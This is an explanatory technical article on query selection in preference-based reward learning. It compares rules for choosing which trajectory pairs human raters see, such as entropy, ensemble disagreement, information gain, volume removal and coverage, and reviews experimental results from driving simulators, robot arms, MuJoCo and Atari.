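# Choosing Which Trajectory Pairs to Show Human Raters in Preference-Based Reward Learning, and Why Results Vary Across Environments

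## How a reward function is learned from comparisons, and how the pairs are chosen

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A rule called the policy chooses the agent's actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings. Preference-based reward learning avoids writing the formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and say which clip is better, and a model infers a reward function that would explain their answers.

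Human raters are the expensive part of learning a reward function from comparisons. An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, so learning a complicated reward function can take hundreds or thousands of answers. Choosing the most instructive pairs helps in some environments and fails in others. Christiano and colleagues, whose experiments on simulated robots and Atari games made the method standard, reported that their own rule for picking pairs made performance worse on some tasks. Whether careful selection helps depends on how the training works and on how the rule defines "instructive".

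### The training loop

The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. In the second, the system draws pairs of segments from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a rater. A segment is a short clip, one or two seconds long in their experiments, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. The third process refits the reward model, a neural network, to all the answers so far. The policy then trains on the new reward and behaves differently, which produces new segments to compare.

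A query is a pair of trajectory segments shown to a rater. The rater can prefer either segment, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the query. The query budget caps the total number of queries. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reward learning, alternates between feedback sessions and periods when the agent acts in the environment. On a simulated two-legged walker, the agent takes 20,000 steps between feedback sessions, and with a budget of 2,000 queries, each session uses 200.

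To learn from the answers, the reward model needs a link between rewards and choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward at step $t$ of a segment, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments. The predicted probability that the rater prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

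The probability that the rater prefers the first segment depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 0.5 if the sums are equal, 0.73 if the first is larger by 1, and 0.9 if the first is larger by 2.2. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Many versions multiply the sums by a constant $\beta$ that represents the rater's consistency. At $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the segment with the larger sum approaches 1.

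Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{i} \big[\, y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i) \,\big],$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first segment of pair $i$, and $y_i$ records the answer: 1 if the rater preferred the first segment, 0 for the second, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the model gave the first segment a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.11 if the rater agrees and 2.3 if the rater does not (in natural logarithms). The slope of the loss, taken with respect to the difference between the two sums, is the predicted probability minus the answer. An answer that the model already predicted with confidence therefore hardly changes it, which is the germ of every method for choosing queries.

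Raters also make mistakes, and under the plain formula a single wrong answer on an obvious pair can produce an enormous loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. They also trained an ensemble of reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers, and averaged the models' normalised outputs to get the reward for the policy. The normalisation is harmless because adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change how two segments of equal length compare.

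### Generating pairs and selecting among them

Two separate decisions determine which pairs a rater sees, though papers often treat them as one. Query generation produces candidate pairs, and query selection picks the ones worth showing to a rater.

Systems usually generate candidate pairs by drawing segments at random from the agent's stored experience and pairing them. Because 1,000 segments already make 499,500 possible pairs, most systems use only a sample. Zhou and Biyik used a pool of 150,000 pairs. In one test of *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several raters with different priorities, the pool held ten times as many pairs as the raters would see. Picking the most uncertain pairs improved modestly on random choice, which already achieved most of the attainable return. Other systems construct pairs deliberately. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019)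 searches over possible trajectories for the most informative pair, which combines generation and selection in a single optimisation.

A selection rule can only choose from the pairs in the pool. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent acts more or less at random at the start of training, and its clips are so alike that a rater can convey little by comparing them. Before making any queries, they therefore train the policy for a while on an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which fills the pool with more varied behaviour.

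The pool of trajectories available for comparison also changes during training. In most active learning, a program picks examples to label from a fixed collection. Here, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the agent's behaviour also determines what there is to label. Every refit of the reward model changes the policy, which changes the visitation distribution, meaning how often the policy reaches each state and action. A query about behaviour that the policy has since abandoned may make the reward model more accurate in a region that no longer matters.

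### The common selection rules

Random selection gives every pair in the pool the same chance of being chosen. It needs no estimate of uncertainty and is the baseline for other methods. Active selection picks pairs by how informative the raters' answers should be for the reward model. Most active selection rules use several reward models, either an ensemble or samples from a probability distribution over reward functions. For a given pair, let $p_m$ be the probability that model $m$ of $M$ assigns to the rater preferring the first segment, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_m$ over the $M$ models.

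Entropy measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no answer is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Entropy selection picks the pairs with the highest entropy, but the way entropy is computed varies between papers. Zhou and Biyik use $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the average prediction. Lee and colleagues use the entropy of a single reward model's prediction. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe averaging the models' separate entropies, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$. These quantities can rank pairs differently.

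Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predictions,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2,$$

and the rule picks the pairs where it is largest. Christiano and colleagues chose their queries this way and called the rule a crude approximation. In their view a query ought to earn its place by the expected value of the information in its answer.

Information gain comes closer to that ideal. It is the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward function from hearing the answer. Computing it directly would mean updating the whole distribution over reward functions for each possible answer to each candidate pair. But the same quantity has a second form, which needs only the predictions:

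$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Bıyık and colleagues interpret the left-hand term as the system's uncertainty about what the rater will say, and the right-hand term as the rater's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the reward function were known. A query scores well when the system cannot predict the answer but the rater can give it confidently, so the chosen questions also tend to be easier to answer.

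Coverage selection ignores the reward models and looks for pairs unlike one another. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, a vector $x_c$ lists all the states in both segments of pair $c$, and the rule seeks a set $S$ of $n$ pairs from the pool $\mathcal C$ that solves

$$\min_{S \subset \mathcal C,\; |S| = n}\;\; \max_{c \in \mathcal C}\;\; \min_{s \in S}\; \lVert x_c - x_s \rVert .$$

Coverage-based selection chooses pairs so that no pair in the pool lies far from its nearest chosen neighbour. Finding the best set exactly takes too long, so a greedy procedure builds it step by step. Coverage matters because a feedback session sends out many queries at once, and the 200 most uncertain pairs may all be versions of the same question. Hybrid rules shortlist pairs by uncertainty, then choose from the shortlist by coverage.

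### Two pairs and three reward models

A small example shows how these rules differ. Suppose three reward models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for candidate pair A, and all three predict 0.5 for candidate pair B.

| Score | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the three entropies | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |
| Ensemble disagreement (variance) | 0.107 | 0 |
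| Information gain | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so its entropy is 1 bit for both and does not distinguish them. The variance for A is $(0.4^2 + 0 + 0.4^2)/3 \approx 0.107$. A's predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so its information gain is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$ bits.

The 0.35 bits is the drop in uncertainty about which model is right, calculated with Bayes' rule. If each model starts with a one-third chance of being right, the uncertainty before the query is 1.58 bits. If the rater prefers the first segment of pair A, the chances become 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the uncertainty falls to 1.23 bits. The opposite answer reverses the order of these chances and lowers the uncertainty by the same amount. For pair B, the chances stay at one third each whatever the rater says, because all three models gave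 that answer the same probability.

Pair A carries epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of the true reward function and which more answers can reduce. Pair B carries aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the answer itself. When two clips are equally good, a rater's choice between them is random, and even a perfect reward model would predict 0.5. The average of the entropies ranks B above A, so a rule based on it favours pairs whose answers are close to random. Kaufmann and colleagues object to the rule because it favours segments with nearly equal returns, which are also the hardest for a person to judge. They add that rules of this kind have nevertheless often beaten random selection in experiments.

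Disagreement and information gain rank A and B the same way, but they can rank other pairs differently. For example, if the models predict 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for pair C and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25 for pair D, then C has the higher variance (0.027 against 0.013) and is chosen by disagreement, while D has the higher information gain (0.11 bits against 0.08). When the predictions lie close together, the gain is roughly the variance divided by $2\ln 2 \cdot \bar p(1-\bar p)$. This divisor shrinks as the average prediction nears 0 or 1, so the same variance gives a larger gain when the models expect a clear answer.

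Some rules also weigh how good the behaviour looks. The algorithm in *UBP2* (2026) draws candidate pairs from stored experience, scores each by the mean of the $p_m$ plus their standard deviation, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Pair A scores 0.83. A pair to which all three models assign 0.95 scores 0.95, so it ranks above Pair A despite having zero information gain.

The zero for pair B may also be wrong. It is correct only if the three models together cover every plausible reward function. Three networks that have never seen a certain kind of behaviour might all output 0.5 for pairs that show it. The variance and the information gain would then both be zero, as they are for pure noise, even though a few answers could have reduced the uncertainty. Both scores inherit the models' faults, and an ensemble of three or five networks is a small sample of the possible reward functions.

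### What counts as success

One rule for choosing pairs can yield a better reward model than another in at least three senses, and papers on query selection do not all measure the same one.

The easiest way to evaluate a reward model is to hold out some answered pairs and check how well the model predicts the answers. Many papers report the average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual answer. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores −0.69, and a perfect one scores 0. The score depends on which pairs are held out. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that these pairs should represent the setting where the reward function will be used.

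The learned reward's closeness to the true reward can be measured only with a simulated rater, a program that answers queries from a known reward function. Comparing the parameters of the two functions is a poor test, because very different parameters can lead to the same behaviour. Ellis and colleagues instead use the EPIC distance, which treats reward functions as identical if they differ only in ways that cannot change the best policy. They criticize information gain for the same reason, because it counts uncertainty about every parameter equally, including parameters that affect only a few trajectories, and can therefore use queries on distinctions that never change what the agent does.

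Another measure is the return of the trained policy, which is the total true reward it collects in an episode. This is what a user ultimately cares about. Lee and colleagues divide it by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from the true reward. The score can exceed 1, since on some tasks in the 2017 experiments, answers from real people gave a more helpful training signal than the true reward did. But return depends on both the quality of the reward model and how well the reinforcement learning goes, which is partly chance, so a poor score can come from either.

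A reward model that predicts held-out comparisons better does not always produce a better policy. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 control datasets, with 60 selected queries each, and found clear differences in held-out log-likelihood. When they trained policies on the resulting reward models, the returns were similar for all five, and equal to or slightly below the return from the true reward. Errors in a reward model affect the policy only where they change its choice of action, so extra accuracy elsewhere does not improve the return. A reward model may also predict held-out comparisons well but be badly wrong about some odd behaviour missing from the test set, and training a policy to maximise the predicted reward is likely to produce that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training, as the behaviour changes,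 guards against this.

### Runs and the spread between them

A run is one complete training from one random seed. Two runs of the same method differ because the initial network weights, the exploratory actions and often the environment itself differ. In preference-based learning, the candidate pairs drawn and the rater's errors also vary between runs. Each run yields one return, and a paper has to summarise the returns from a handful of runs.

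The standard deviation $s$ describes how widely the runs scatter around their mean, while a 95% confidence interval describes how far off the mean itself might be. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains the distinction and gives the usual approximation for the interval, the mean plus or minus $1.96\, s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ runs. With a standard deviation of 200, the interval shrinks from ±124 for ten runs to ±39 for a hundred, but the standard deviation stays near 200. A shaded band on a learning curve may show either quantity, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how reliable the method is.

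With few runs, even a 95% confidence interval can mislead. The usual factor of 1.96 assumes many runs; for five runs it should be about 2.8. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of ten runs of a standard algorithm on a simple navigation task, where four common kinds of interval did not contain the mean of 250 runs. A low spread among a few runs is weak evidence that the true spread is low.

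In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues compared an algorithm with itself on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Even with 100 runs on each side, the median scores could differ by 20%. Most papers use between three and ten runs. As a more reliable summary, they recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs. To put an interval around it, they resample the runs with replacement many times, recompute the interquartile mean each time, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. This bootstrap interval worked well with about ten or more runs but was too narrow with three.

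The interquartile mean can hide variation between runs. Suppose eight runs end with returns of 50, 610, 640, 660, 680, 700, 720 and 740. The mean is 600 and the standard deviation is 226, both heavily influenced by the one failed run. The interquartile mean is 670, and it would still be 670 if the failed run had reached 600. This is useful for estimating typical performance, but it means that a selection rule that makes one training run in eight collapse can look exactly as good as a rule that never does. Only the standard deviation or the individual returns would reveal the difference.

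## Driving and robot arms with hand-written reward features

Active selection has its strongest early record in problems where a person has already done most of the work of describing the reward. The designer writes down a handful of features, each a number computed from a trajectory, such as a simulated car's speed or its distance from the centre of the lane. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is then a weighted sum of its features,

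$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_d\Phi_d(\xi),$$

and the raters' answers only have to pin down the weights $w$. The driving experiments have four or five of them. With so few unknowns, a computer can maintain a probability distribution over all possible weights and update it with Bayes' rule after every answer, where a neural network's thousands of parameters force most systems to make do with a small ensemble. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

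$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w\cdot\varphi)}, \qquad \varphi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B),$$

so the two clips enter the calculation only through $\varphi$, the difference between their features.

### How one answer cuts the space of weights

A car's reward might be a weighted sum of two features, its speed and its distance from the car ahead. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes which of two clips has the higher reward, so for a rater who makes no mistakes, only the direction of the weight vector $w$ matters. That direction is an angle on a circle, with the speed weight on the horizontal axis and the distance weight on the vertical axis. Before the rater answers any questions, all 360 degrees are equally likely.

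Suppose clips A and B keep the same distance from the car ahead, but A is one unit faster, so $\varphi = (1, 0)$. If the rater prefers A, the speed weight must be positive, which rules out the left half of the circle. The distance weight is exactly as uncertain as before, because it cancels out when both clips keep the same distance. A second pair that differs only in speed would add no information, since the answer is already certain.

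The next pair should therefore differ only in distance, with $\varphi = (0, 1)$. If the rater prefers the larger distance, both weights are positive and the angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees. A pair in which one clip is one unit faster and one unit closer, $\varphi = (1, -1)$, then tests the trade-off between speed and distance. If the rater prefers the slower clip, the angle lies between 45 and 90 degrees. To halve that range again, the faster clip in the following pair should gain about 2.4 units of speed for each unit of distance it loses. Each pair defines a line through the centre of the circle at right angles to $\varphi$, and the rater's answer rules out one side. Ten pairs that each halve the range narrow 360 degrees to about a third of a degree.

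Raters do make mistakes, so in practice the cut is soft. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each $w$ by the probability of the observed answer under that $w$. If the clips differ by one unit of speed, a rater with a speed weight of 0.8 prefers the faster clip 69% of the time, and a rater with a weight of −0.8 does so 31% of the time. Seeing that answer makes 0.8 about 2.2 times as likely as before, relative to −0.8. If the clips differ by five units, the two figures become 98% and 2%, and the factor is 55. A pair with a big difference cuts almost cleanly, while a pair of nearly identical clips hardly cuts at all. (With soft cuts, a question about speed alone can also shift the estimate for distance, but only after a trade-off question has linked the two weights.)

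### Early gains and ties on four control tasks

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, kept a distribution over the parameters of a policy instead of a reward. These parameters were between 12 and 100 weights on hand-chosen features of the current state. A simulated rater saw two short clips that began in the same state and preferred, with some noise, the one closer to what a hand-designed target policy would have done.

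They compared random querying with two active rules. Query by disagreement draws two policies from the current distribution and sends their clips to the rater only if the policies behave clearly differently from the same starting state. Expected belief change generates a set of candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer should shift the distribution most. It did slightly better on every task except the bicycle, but was about ten times slower to compute.

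| Task | Policy parameters | Active against random | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a weak car out of a valley | 16 | More than 500 random queries to match 50 active ones | Random pairs were hard to tell apart and repeated earlier ones |
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 12 | Large gain | The same |
| Acrobot: swing a two-link robot upright | 12 | Slight gain | Random querying needed only 25 queries |
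| Bicycle: keep a bicycle from falling | 100 | Slight gain | Bad policies were easy to spot and good ones were not rare |

How often a random pair is informative predicts the gain better than the size of the problem does. The bicycle policy has by far the most parameters and gained almost nothing. In Mountain Car, large regions of the parameter space produce nearly identical driving, so two policies drawn at random usually give the rater nothing to choose between. Random pairs are more often informative in the bicycle task, partly because Wilson and colleagues started every clip near balance, where a poor policy is soon easy to recognize. They did this because most starting positions lead to a fall whatever the policy does.

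Random querying drew its policies from the initial distribution throughout, while both active rules drew theirs from the distribution updated by the answers so far. Some of the tenfold saving may therefore come from generating better candidates rather than from selecting among them. Choosing randomly among pairs drawn from the updated distribution would have separated the two effects.

### Constructing the pair that removes the most volume

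Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the idea to reward weights and built each pair from scratch. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail. The weights start out uniformly distributed inside a ball of radius 1. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the distribution by the probability of that answer without rescaling the result, so its total, called the volume, shrinks. The best query is the one that removes the most volume even if the rater gives the less helpful answer:

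$$\max_{\varphi}\; \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)\big],\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)\big]\Big\}.$$

The algorithm estimates these averages from weight vectors sampled from the current distribution. It then uses numerical optimisation to adjust the car's steering and acceleration in both clips until the score stops rising. Not every $\varphi$ is achievable, because the clips must obey the car's physics. The optimiser also chooses the starting positions and the other car's movements, which are the same in both clips.

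Choosing one query at a time in this way is guaranteed to remove a share $1-\epsilon$ of the volume that the best possible strategy removes, using at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many queries. For a 95% share, that is three times as many. The proof ignores errors from sampling and from the optimiser, and the optimiser's errors turned out to matter.

Sadigh and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator with five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, speed, heading, and distance from the other car. A simulated rater with known weights answered without error. They measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the estimate improves. One baseline drew two weight vectors from the current distribution and compared the best trajectory for each, in a randomly chosen scene. Another searched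 a fixed sample of pairs for the highest score, whereas the full method constructed a pair. The full method beat both baselines, with $t(1999) = 122$ and $t(1999) = 35$. These very large statistics show that a difference exists, but not how big it is. They also rest on 2,000 paired measurements. Since learning ran for about 200 queries, many of these were probably successive readings from the same run, which are not independent.

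Sadigh also ran an experiment in which the algorithms could choose any feature difference $\varphi$, without having to produce two drivable trajectories. Active selection still helped, but constructing pairs no longer beat searching a fixed sample. A sample covers a space of five feature differences well enough, but the much larger space of possible manoeuvres is harder to cover, so constructing pairs with an optimiser helped there.

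Sadigh also tested the method on people, who each answered ten queries. Their answers adjusted a common starting distribution. They rated the driving that resulted from their learned weights above driving from perturbed weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can learn individual preferences. Sadigh attributed this to the features and the simulator.

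### Asking ten questions at once

The rater has to wait while each pair is constructed. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured between 79 and 189 seconds per query on five simulated tasks when queries were chosen one at a time. They proposed choosing ten at a time from a pool of 500,000 pairs sampled in advance, which reduced the average to between 3.8 and 5.7 seconds. As they acknowledge, the comparison somewhat favours the batch method, because the one-at-a-time method had to optimise over continuous controls instead of choosing from an existing pool.

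Ten queries chosen together can be nearly the same question, and coverage selection guards against this risk. In the two-feature example, the ten highest-scoring pairs might all lie close to $\varphi = (1, -1)$, so one answer would determine the answers to most of the others.

Bıyık and Sadigh compared four ways to choose ten pairs. Greedy selection, the baseline, takes the ten pairs whose answers are hardest to predict. The other three methods start with the 200 least predictable pairs. Medoid selection groups these into ten clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central member of each. Boundary medoid selection does the same, but first discards every pair that isn't on the outer boundary of the set, which pushes the choices further apart. Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two closest pairs and drops the one with the more predictable answer, until ten are left.

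The four rules finished in that order, with greedy selection worst, when results were averaged over ten runs on an artificial system whose control inputs were the features themselves. All four beat random selection, and the one-at-a-time method beat all four. Batches need some extra queries because the later queries in a batch are chosen without the answers to the earlier ones.

The ordering did not hold on every task. The one-at-a-time method did poorly on Lunar Lander, where a craft must touch down on a pad, and on Tosser, where a robot throws an object into a basket, and the batch methods overtook it. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser got stuck on mediocre pairs. Searching a fixed sample beat constructing pairs on these two tasks, the reverse of the result in the driving study. Both methods were designed to maximise essentially the same score, so the difference lies in query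 generation, meaning how well each could find high-scoring pairs.

Ten people then answered 150 queries each on the driving and tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. This time the learned weights reflected individual differences. One participant preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the tossing preferences fell into four groups, depending partly on which basket people aimed for.

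Combining uncertainty with variety still works in this kind of problem. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) applies the combination to a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. With 20 pairs selected from a pool of 280, the learned controller came within about 10%, on average, of one trained on all 280, on both reported measures.

### Why two identical clips can win

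Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that volume removal can give its highest score to a query that teaches the system nothing. Let $\bar p$ be the probability, averaged over the current distribution of weights, that the rater prefers clip A. The expected volume removed is $2\bar p(1 - \bar p)$, which peaks at one half when $\bar p = 0.5$. If both clips are the same, every weight vector predicts either answer with equal probability, so $\bar p = 0.5$ and the pair gets the highest possible score. The rater's answer then halves the density everywhere, which removes half the volume but leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged.

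The volume score depends only on the average prediction, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of that prediction, $H(\bar p)$. An informative pair can therefore score the same as one that raters would answer almost at random. Suppose only two candidate speed weights remain, 0.8 and −0.8, and they are equally likely. A pair that differs by 0.1 units of speed and a pair that differs by five units both have $\bar p = 0.5$ and the same volume score, but the information gain is 0.001 bits for the first and 0.87 bits for the second. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half leads to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which no one can tell apart by eye.

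They argue that volume removal still worked in practice because the optimiser usually fails to find the best-scoring pair and settles on another high-scoring pair, which tends to be more useful. A second possible reason is that, in the driving work, Sadigh sped up sampling by replacing the logistic curve with $\min(1, \exp(\pm w\cdot\varphi))$, with the sign given by the rater's answer. For identical clips this function equals 1 whatever the weights, so a score computed from it would be zero, and the flaw, which the theorem establishes for the exact logistic formula, would disappear.

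Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which gives identical clips the lowest possible score, zero. Information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal, and a similar guarantee holds for choosing queries one at a time. They also derived a stopping rule that assigns each query a cost, such as the rater's time, in the same units as information gain, and stops when no available query's expected gain exceeds its cost. Stopping then is optimal because the expected gain from any one query cannot grow as more answers come in.

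In simulation, they drew 100 random weight vectors for each of four environments: the artificial system, driving, tossing, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. Both rules chose from the same 500,000 pairs, so any difference between them could not come from how the pairs were generated. Information gain aligned the estimated weights with the true ones faster in all four environments. It also led the simulated raters to give fewer wrong answers, especially in the early queries, but only slightly fewer than random selection did. Random pairs are often quite easy to judge, but they lack relevance to the remaining uncertainty.

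Letting raters answer "about equal" helped both rules. In the model for this option, raters give that answer 46% of the time for two equally good clips at the setting used in the simulations, so identical clips no longer have the top volume score. Information gain still learned faster. The option helped partly because it reduced wrong answers and partly because "about equal" is informative, since it places $w$ close to the cutting line. When the researchers discarded those answers, learning slowed in three of the four environments.

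The user study compared the same two rules with people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 on a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 queries in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain queries easier in all three settings ($p < 0.005$). They also reported fewer information-gain pairs that they could not tell apart, a significant difference for driving ($p < 0.05$) and tossing ($p < 0.005$). When shown the best trajectory under each set of learned weights, they preferred the one from information gain on both simulated tasks ($p < 0.05$). This last result matters most because it concerns the behaviour that people actually got. The study did not test random selection, so it does not show how much effort either active rule would have saved a real person by comparison. *Learning Reward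 Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which extends this work, again reports faster learning with information gain in every case.

### Three assumptions behind the gains

All of the reward-learning experiments above rely on a short list of features. Sampling weight vectors accurately is feasible in four or six dimensions but becomes slower and less reliable as the list grows. Even with few features, a choice between two trajectories gives little information, so Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations of the task to narrow the distribution over weights before asking any questions (*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*).

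The reward must also be linear in the features. If a driver likes speed up to a point and dislikes it beyond that, no weight on speed can express the preference, and the distribution will narrow around a wrong weight. A designer can add a feature for the deviation from a target speed, as the driving studies did, but must know the target in advance. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) relaxes the linearity assumption by modeling the reward with a Gaussian process, which also estimates its uncertainty at every point, and still chooses the queries actively. The reward can then be nonlinear in the features, but it still cannot depend on a feature that the designer left out. If two clips differ only in how abruptly the car brakes, and no feature measures braking, then $\varphi = 0$ and the rater's strong preference looks like noise.

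Finally, the methods need a simulator that can produce any trajectory on demand. Sadigh's optimiser works through the equations of the car's motion, and Wilson and colleagues had to be able to start a clip from any state they chose. A simulator also keeps the set of possible queries fixed, so a sharp turn is as easy to show in the hundredth query as in the first, whatever the raters have answered in between. Once the weights are known, the optimiser can compute good behaviour directly. An agent that learns by trial and error can only show raters what its own policies have done.

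## MuJoCo robots and Atari games, 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could show raters only clips of their agents' behavior. They trained agents on eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. The robots had to run, hop, swim, reach for a target or balance a pole. The games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The agents never received the true reward, and the researchers removed some indirect clues to it. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent could learn to stay upright because its episodes last longer. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the raters' answers, and they blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

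Contractors answered the queries in some runs, and in the others a simulated rater always preferred the segment with more true reward. With 700 queries, agents trained on the learned reward came close to the average return of agents trained on the true reward on every robot task, but their training was less stable and their returns varied more between runs.

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to training on the game's score. Agents on Seaquest and Qbert caught up more slowly, and agents on Breakout and Space Invaders never caught up. On Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so simulated answers taught it little. Contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained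 on the game's score.

### How disagreement picked the queries

The ensemble had three reward models, each trained on a random resample that left out about 37% of the raters' answers. When few answers cover some kind of behaviour, one model may have trained on an informative example that the other two missed, so their predictions diverge. Their predictions agree when many answers cover the behaviour, because all three models have then trained on similar evidence.

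For each batch, the system drew candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, ten times as many as the rater would see. Each of the three models predicted the rater's answer for every pair, and the system kept the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance across the three predictions. The system therefore scored about 7,000 pairs in a robot run with 700 queries and about 55,000 in an Atari run with 5,500.

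Queries followed a fixed schedule. On the robots, a quarter of the queries showed clips from an untrained policy. After that, the query rate fell in proportion to $2\times10^6/(T+2\times10^6)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far, halving by frame two million. On Atari, 500 queries showed clips from the untrained policy, and the rate halved by frame five million. Asking more queries early gives the policy a usable reward sooner, but it also uses them when the ensemble is least useful for choosing pairs. Before the first answers arrive, the three networks disagree only because their initial weights are random.

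### Random selection in the ablations

Christiano and colleagues ran six ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes, all with simulated raters. The robot curves average five runs of 700 queries each, and the Atari curves average three runs of 5,500 queries each.

| Variant | What changed | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Uniform choice of pairs, three reward models kept | Better than disagreement on some tasks |
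| No ensemble | One reward model, and also random queries | Learning curves only |
| No online queries | All queries from the start of training | Poor, with bizarre behaviour |
| No regularisation | Dropout alone to prevent overfitting | Learning curves only |
| No segments (robots only) | Segments one step long | Many more comparisons needed for the same result |
| Target | The model fits each segment's true total reward instead of comparisons | Much worse on robots, mixed on Atari |

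The paper presents its comparison with random queries as one learning curve per task, with no table of final returns. It reports that choosing by disagreement "actually impairs performance" on some tasks, but does not name them or give the size of the loss. Clarke's (2019) Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, tried to explain the pattern. It groups the tasks by whether disagreement beat random selection, made no significant difference or did harm.

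On the robots, better queries could hardly have raised the final return by much. With 700 answers, the full method nearly matched the return from training on the true reward, and with 1,400 it slightly exceeded it. A better selection rule could still have sped up learning at this budget. Breakout and Space Invaders left far more room for improvement, since even 5,500 answers did not close the gap to the true reward.

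The "no ensemble" variant uses a single reward model and random queries, because measuring disagreement requires at least two models. If it does worse than the full system, the cause could be the random queries or the loss of the ensemble, which also averages out the errors of individual reward models. Comparing the full system with the random-query variant isolates the effect of query selection, while comparing the random-query and no-ensemble variants isolates the effect of averaging.

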